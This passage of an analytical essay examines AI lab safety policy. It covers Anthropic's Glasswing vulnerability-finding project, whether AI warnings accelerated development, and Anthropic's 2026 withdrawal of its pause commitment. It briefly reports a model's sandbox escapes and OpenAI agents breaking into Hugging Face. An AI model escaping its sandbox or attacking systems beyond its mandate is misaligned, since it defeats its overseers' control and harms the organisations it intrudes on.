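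The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. As the year went on, it became harder to excuse the lack of patches by saying the reports were new. The security company VulnCheck (2026), in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

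The 217 fixes are 0.6 per cent of the 37,966 findings, but that figure makes the project look worse than it was, because the total includes findings that never reached a maintainer. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, put the number reported in the thousands, so maintainers had still fixed at most about one in ten. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, defends Anthropic more strongly by pointing out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products. The project may have done most of its good through these private repairs, which outsiders cannot measure.

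It is even harder to know what attackers would have done. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The number could be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time or because attackers were never interested in them, and the figure hardly helps to tell which.

The restriction may have mattered more than the warning, since attackers could not use a model they did not have. But it could only delay them. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos to be a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security executive Alex Stamos estimated that defenders had about six months before models with published weights became a threat. Platformer also noted that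 critics often see such warnings as marketing. The institute's tests make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, even if it welcomed the publicity.

Anthropic has since widened access, opening its most capable models in October to security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding flaws and less likely to escape from sandboxes (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

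Anthropic's announcement did not define the attacks the company feared, so it is unclear whether its forecast has already come true. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. This was an AI-driven attack on a real company, but no criminal ordered it, so it would not count if Anthropic meant a wave of organised crime.

Anthropic seems to have expected the burden on maintainers and accepted it. In April, it had already donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, partly to help maintainers cope, and had listed sorting bug reports among the practices that might need to change. It may still have underestimated how far the reports would outpace the repairs.

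### Whether warnings sped up the race

Some people think warnings about powerful AI helped bring it about. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj points out that researchers worried about AI helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that made chatbots useful. Others from the same circle worked out how predictably language models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. henryaj concedes all this might have happened anyway.

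Statements by founders and investors support part of the claim. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. Musk had said in 2014 that he invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. In 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a prominent critic, but he was well placed to know why he had started OpenAI.

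There is also good evidence that large companies would have invested heavily in AI even without any warnings. In 2012, Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid for a tiny company that Geoffrey Hinton had formed with two students, because their program had just won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After ChatGPT's success, its number of users was reason enough to invest.

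But companies can invest in AI without racing to build the most general system possible. Google had the transformer for more than five years before it released a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. If, as henryaj suspects, nobody else was eager to pay for large language models at the time, the race would have started later, with different companies leading.

Biggs's test is whether AI would have developed differently if the founders had believed something else. The timing and the companies involved probably would have been different. Altman's email also shows how the misunderstanding Biggs requires could arise. Someone who builds AI because they believe it is coming anyway will naturally take its arrival as proof that it was.

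A formula in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* shows how a forecast can be partly self-fulfilling. The new chance of an event is a weighted average of the forecast and the chance without it:

new chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original chance

The weight α measures how far a forecast moves the actual chance of an event towards the forecast chance. Suppose very capable AI originally had a 40 per cent chance of arriving by some date, prominent writers forecast 80 per cent, and α is 0.25. The new chance is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the forecast added 10 percentage points to the original 40. If the AI then arrives on time, the writers seem vindicated and their critics can accuse them of causing it, but both conclusions are mostly wrong. Nobody knows the real values, though α was probably larger when a few enthusiasts ran the field than after ChatGPT's release.

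Anyone making this charge also needs to specify which prediction is supposed to have fulfilled itself. The prediction that powerful AI would arrive may have helped to fulfil itself. The predicted catastrophe has not happened, and some of the people alarmed by the prospect became safety researchers, who may be making it less likely. Anthropic's hoped-for "race to the top", in which labs copy one another's safety measures, would be a welcome self-fulfilling prediction.

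This case fits Merton's fifth cause best of the three. People who published warnings to make the world more careful probably did not expect some readers to found competing AI companies in response. The evidence that the warnings affected who built frontier AI is fairly strong, but the evidence that there would have been no race without them is weak.

### Forecasts that allow for their readers

Forecasters can state how they expect readers to react. In the cyberattack example, the expert could publish a 90 per cent chance if nobody reacts and a 56 per cent chance given the expected reaction. Readers might focus only on the more frightening number and react more than the expert expected. But the expert could then see that they had underestimated the reaction, without having to conclude that the danger was imaginary.

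A conditional forecast specifies the circumstances in which it applies. For example, a lab might predict that a serious attack will occur within six months if a model as capable as its own becomes freely available while maintainers have patched fewer than half of the serious flaws reported to them. If maintainers have patched most of the flaws and no attack occurs, the forecast isn't wrong, because its conditions weren't met. But nobody can check the forecast unless those conditions occur. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks are also conditional, since they specify a response if a model crosses them, though a burdensome response can discourage staff from reporting a crossing honestly.

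Comparisons would provide better evidence than any wording. Biggs describes an experiment in which researchers choose students at random, tell their teacher that these students have high potential, and later compare their results with those of their classmates. Anthropic finds flaws faster than it can report them, so it could report equally serious ones in random order and see what happens to those that wait. This would show fairly quickly whether reports lead to repairs. It would reveal little about attacks, because only two of 442 flaws were exploited and any difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

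The easiest remedy is to record in advance what would count as success. In 2019 OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy again after six months, and in 2026 Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Both published on time, but neither had set a target, so Anthropic could describe 75 patches for 530 flaws as an early figure while Schneier described much the same record as almost nothing.

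A useful target for a warning has to cover both the precautions people take and the harm that follows. If maintainers patch most of the serious flaws and no wave of attacks follows, the warning may have worked. If they patch few, comparable models become widely available and still no attacks follow, the warning was probably exaggerated. A lab that records only the number of attacks cannot distinguish these outcomes. It should also define in advance which flaws count as serious, so that it can't meet its target by counting the ones that are easiest to repair.

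## Policy reversals and the case of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment is unusually easy to study, because every version of the policy is public and the person who led the rewrite explained the decision at length.

The case of Anthropic's pause commitment raises two questions that people often treat as one: why the 2023 policy did not achieve what Anthropic hoped, and why Anthropic changed it in 2026. They need separate answers because a company can keep a disappointing policy or abandon one that works.

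### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at level 2. A model would need level 3 safeguards if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal. It could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

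In bold type on the second page, Anthropic wrote that following this scheme implied a commitment to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it described its level 3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints". To leave a margin for error, it would test a model each time effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

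Anthropic's pause commitment allowed only narrow exceptions. The company wrote that a dangerous model of its own would not be acceptable just because other companies had dangerous models. It could imagine loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company expected most changes to be incremental.

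In 2026 Anthropic listed four hopes it had held for the policy. It had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and that other companies would adopt similar policies, which might later shape laws. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and that by the time models reached the highest levels, governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. Anthropic wrote this list in hindsight and could have made its hopes seem clearer than they were, but it had already said in its 2023 announcement that it hoped to inspire policymakers and other companies.

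The company revised the policy often, as the changelog that Anthropic publishes with it shows.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough below a threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
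| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that level 3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified that Anthropic may still choose to pause; redefined the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
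| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; guaranteed fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

The 2024 version also widened the escape clause. Under wording still used in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, so a reader of the main text could easily have missed that the pause now depended on what rivals did.

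### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies do. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by states, into the recommendations. It kept its level 3 protections, its anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

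It added two kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report. The roadmap sets public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. The report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use. If the company thinks AI is very dangerous but wants to proceed partly because its own models add little to the danger, it must explain this in the report. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

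Two promises to delay remain in an appendix. Anthropic will wait for a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it is building. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Checking either condition requires knowledge of competitors' secret work, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

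GovAI describes the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it does not know, the new rule lets it continue where the old one favoured caution.

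### Why the 2023 policy did not work as hoped

Part of the old policy did work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led its rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. This required filters, exemptions for trusted customers and cooperation from many busy departments, and he doubts the company would have managed it without the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

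Thresholds did not produce the hoped-for agreement about danger, largely because of ignorance. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had acknowledged in 2023 that testing for dangerous abilities was a young field, but nobody else had a decisive test that it could have used instead.

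Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was hard even to define. Under the February 2026 definition, a model would cross it by compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace of progress itself, and in April the company specified the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. In July the company added that a model would not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

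Anthropic's hope that governments would help failed mainly because of error. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Optimism was reasonable in the autumn of 2023, when the White House issued an order on AI safety and Britain held an international summit on it. But Anthropic could have seen that governments might do too little without predicting American politics. When METR described responsible scaling policies that September, it covered this possibility and suggested letting a company continue in some circumstances if reckless rivals would not stop. The first version of Anthropic's policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency.

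The company also misjudged what it could do alone. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. Nine months later, it thought the higher levels of safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The report was from 2024, so Anthropic could have used it in May 2025, though it had not yet specified exactly what the higher levels would require.

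Basic values may have contributed to these unrealistic requirements. Karnofsky writes that he and others derived the goals from abstract views about what would make the risk low, not from what a company could achieve. This resembles acting on a principle without considering the consequences, although Karnofsky, at least, had considered them and knew the goals might be too hard to meet. He already doubted that a company could protect its weights from states if powerful AI came very soon. He also expected companies to object to unrealistic goals, but thought it worth starting towards them anyway.

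The policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose that an assessor thinks wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Wrongly declaring a safe model dangerous costs c units. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, declaring it so is better on average when:

p × 100 > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (100 + c)

If declaring a model dangerous only obliges the company to add filters, c might be 10, and the assessor should make the declaration once the chance of danger exceeds about 9 per cent. If it obliges the company to pause for years, c might be 400, and the assessor should wait until the chance exceeds 80 per cent. An honest assessor could therefore reach different decisions on the same evidence, depending on what a declaration requires of the company. An assessor who cared mainly about the company would be even more reluctant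 to declare the model dangerous.

This resembles a self-defeating prediction, because publishing a rule changes the behaviour the rule depends on. It differs in that no forecast fails, and the model is just as dangerous whatever the assessor reports. Karnofsky says that he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He was well placed to observe this, but he also wanted the policy changed.

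On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, though it admitted that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out. The decision looks suspicious but is weak evidence, because Anthropic had little to gain by denying that the model had crossed. Crossing would have required only security that the company already had and a written case that it had controlled the risks from a model with goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway.

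Under the but-for test, Anthropic's misjudgement of governments matters most. If it had expected so little help from them, it would have had good reason to write different requirements for the highest levels. Clearer tests might have produced more agreement about danger, but governments that put competitiveness first might still have done little. Competition meant that pausing alone would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so their existence does not explain its lack of foresight.

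### Why Anthropic changed the policy in 2026

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Judging by the new policy, competition passes the but-for test here, since Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead. But this is not a case of immediate interest in Merton's sense, because Anthropic foresaw that it might one day release a model it considered dangerous and accepted that possibility. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, also discusses at length how it might weaken regulation or encourage other companies to do less.

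The decision was also supported by the belief that safety depends on Anthropic staying near the front, which resembles the broader argument for building frontier AI. Without that belief, falling behind during a pause would have been only a commercial loss. But a company that cared only about money would probably have dropped the commitment too. Either motive could have been enough, so the but-for test cannot show which one caused the decision. The belief also does not look like an unexamined value, because Karnofsky thinks that pausing alone could be the best option in some future circumstances.

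Ambiguous tests also contributed. A pause might persuade others to act if the company could prove its model was dangerous. But Karnofsky expects a long period in which Anthropic can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, and he thinks a pause then would look like a false alarm. He also doubts that rivals want joint restraint. In the game between two labs, each would rather both test fully than both hurry, but he thinks some real companies just behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

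The approaching thresholds explain the timing better than any of this, since none of it was new in February 2026. Karnofsky writes that he had long since given up on sufficient regulation coming soon. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky knew of no plausible way to meet the security requirements by then without something like a pause. He wanted to change the policy before it stopped a particular model, because a last-minute change would have sent rivals a worse message.

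### Whether the pause was a promise

Karnofsky denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal of such policies. He says their purpose was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about risks. He thought of the first version as a draft and did not expect people to treat it as a hard commitment that was very difficult to revise, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

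His account is credible as a description of his own aims, since METR's 2023 text already contained an escape clause. It is less credible as an account of what Anthropic told people, because he did not work there in 2023 and the company announced a commitment to pause in bold type in its document. Readers who took the commitment literally made an ordinary mistake, and Anthropic could have foreseen it.

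Some Anthropic employees read the policy the same way. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Hubinger has since explained that he meant the policy drew clear lines, not that the company would never move them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger's written reply is stronger evidence than Habryka's memory of conversations, but the two are consistent.

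Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objected that the company had benefited from a promise and should answer for breaking it. Mowshowitz agreed, and was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before it needed to. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never trusted the policy. These critics disagree with Karnofsky less about the merits of pausing alone than about what a company owes to people who relied on its word, including those who decided to work there or support it.

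Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first viewed the change rather negatively but became more positive. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought that keeping the promise and then using the escape clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot, and that it was better to admit the constraint. They also valued the new reports, though Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

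The criticism continued. On 18 November 2026, The Next Web reported, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawal of the pause commitment. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object to the withdrawal of the pause commitment.

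Anthropic has publicly answered the charge of racing with an argument about collective action: if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. In the summer of 2026 it paused training even though its new policy did not require it to, so its conduct supports the critics less than its policy does. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended and costly period. A pause of a few weeks may not qualify, but it shows that Anthropic was still willing to pause after dropping its commitment to do so.

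### OpenAI's clause and Google's weapons pledge

In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar escape clause to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might lower its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the updated framework, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the category in which it had rated GPT-4o a medium risk.

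OpenAI set out its conditions more fully than Anthropic had in its footnote. But if several labs adopt such a clause, one careless developer can give all of them a reason to do less on safety. The clause exists to deal with this pressure, so OpenAI plainly foresaw it, and any weakening under the clause would be a consequence OpenAI had accepted.

In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its rules to make them stricter, after the attack on Hugging Face had shown that they were too weak. By November it required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. Anthropic, by contrast, had loosened its policy because it expected future requirements to be unworkable.

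Google's reversal is simpler. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company pledged not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

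Ambiguous thresholds cannot explain why Google dropped its promise not to work on weapons, because Google needed no test to know whether it was building one. The promise was also possible to keep, while the higher levels of Anthropic's policy may not have been. The remaining possible motives are interest in government contracts, a changed view of what democracies need, or both, and the executives' explanation is consistent with either. Merton's causes explain little here, because working on weapons is a direct and obvious result of dropping a promise not to.

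### Designing commitments that last

A lab can set goals that it has a realistic chance of meeting. Karnofsky compares this to a race, where someone trying to beat a personal record runs faster than someone trying to beat the world record. The first results are modest. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had achieved two goals from its Roadmap, which were to launch some ambitious security projects and to complete an internal report. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones. An achievable goal may also fall far short of what safety requires, so a lab should publish the gap between the two, as Anthropic says it will.

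Narrow goals can distort priorities even when a lab meets them. Karnofsky worried that the old policy's focus on preventing the theft of model weights had led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security. Months later, the company discovered that its cybersecurity tests had been connected to the internet. There is no evidence that the policy caused this lapse, but it was the kind of problem he had in mind.

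Separating risk reports from automatic penalties would reduce the pressure to declare a model safe. In the earlier calculation, the assessor would report a 30 per cent chance of danger, and someone else would decide what to do. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly separate the two, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve both the assessment and the resulting plans, so they still know how a frank report could harm the company. Outside assessors would have less reason to understate the risk. Version 3.0 requires them only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is significantly redacted, though the Trust has since gained the power to request a review at any time.

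A lab could also state in advance what would justify weakening a commitment and how much notice it will give. Anthropic may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. A notice period of 60 days would give staff and outsiders time to object, and an exception for emergencies could require the company to publish its reasons. A lab could also bar itself from weakening a safeguard while a model that needs it awaits release. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3 protections, Anthropic excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from its level 3 security standard. The company argued that such insiders had little effect on the risks in question. That may be true, but under such a rule it would have had to settle the matter earlier.

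Any weakening of the policy could require approval from someone outside the company's management. Currently, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Giving the Trust a veto would be a small legal step, but it would help only if the trustees were willing to use it. They would also need to allow changes that loosen one rule to make room for a better one. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its legally required framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need permission to make the change.

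The main objection to flexible policies is that a lab can use the flexibility to do nothing. Karnofsky concedes this and admits that the new policy does not force Anthropic to make its Roadmaps or Risk Reports any good. He replies that outsiders can compare what different companies publish and put pressure on those that do badly. He adds that a company with no real interest in safety would abandon a strict commitment as soon as it became burdensome. His reply depends on other companies publishing comparable reports and on readers being able to judge them despite redactions. He also undervalues a strict promise that a company eventually breaks, because breaking it at least alerts everyone that something has changed.

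Karnofsky's case also rests on a prediction that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework seems to have contributed to the company's restrictions on Astra. OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks, so he may still be right about pauses that would last years. But the episode is a reason to keep some firm commitments for dangers that a lab can address in weeks.
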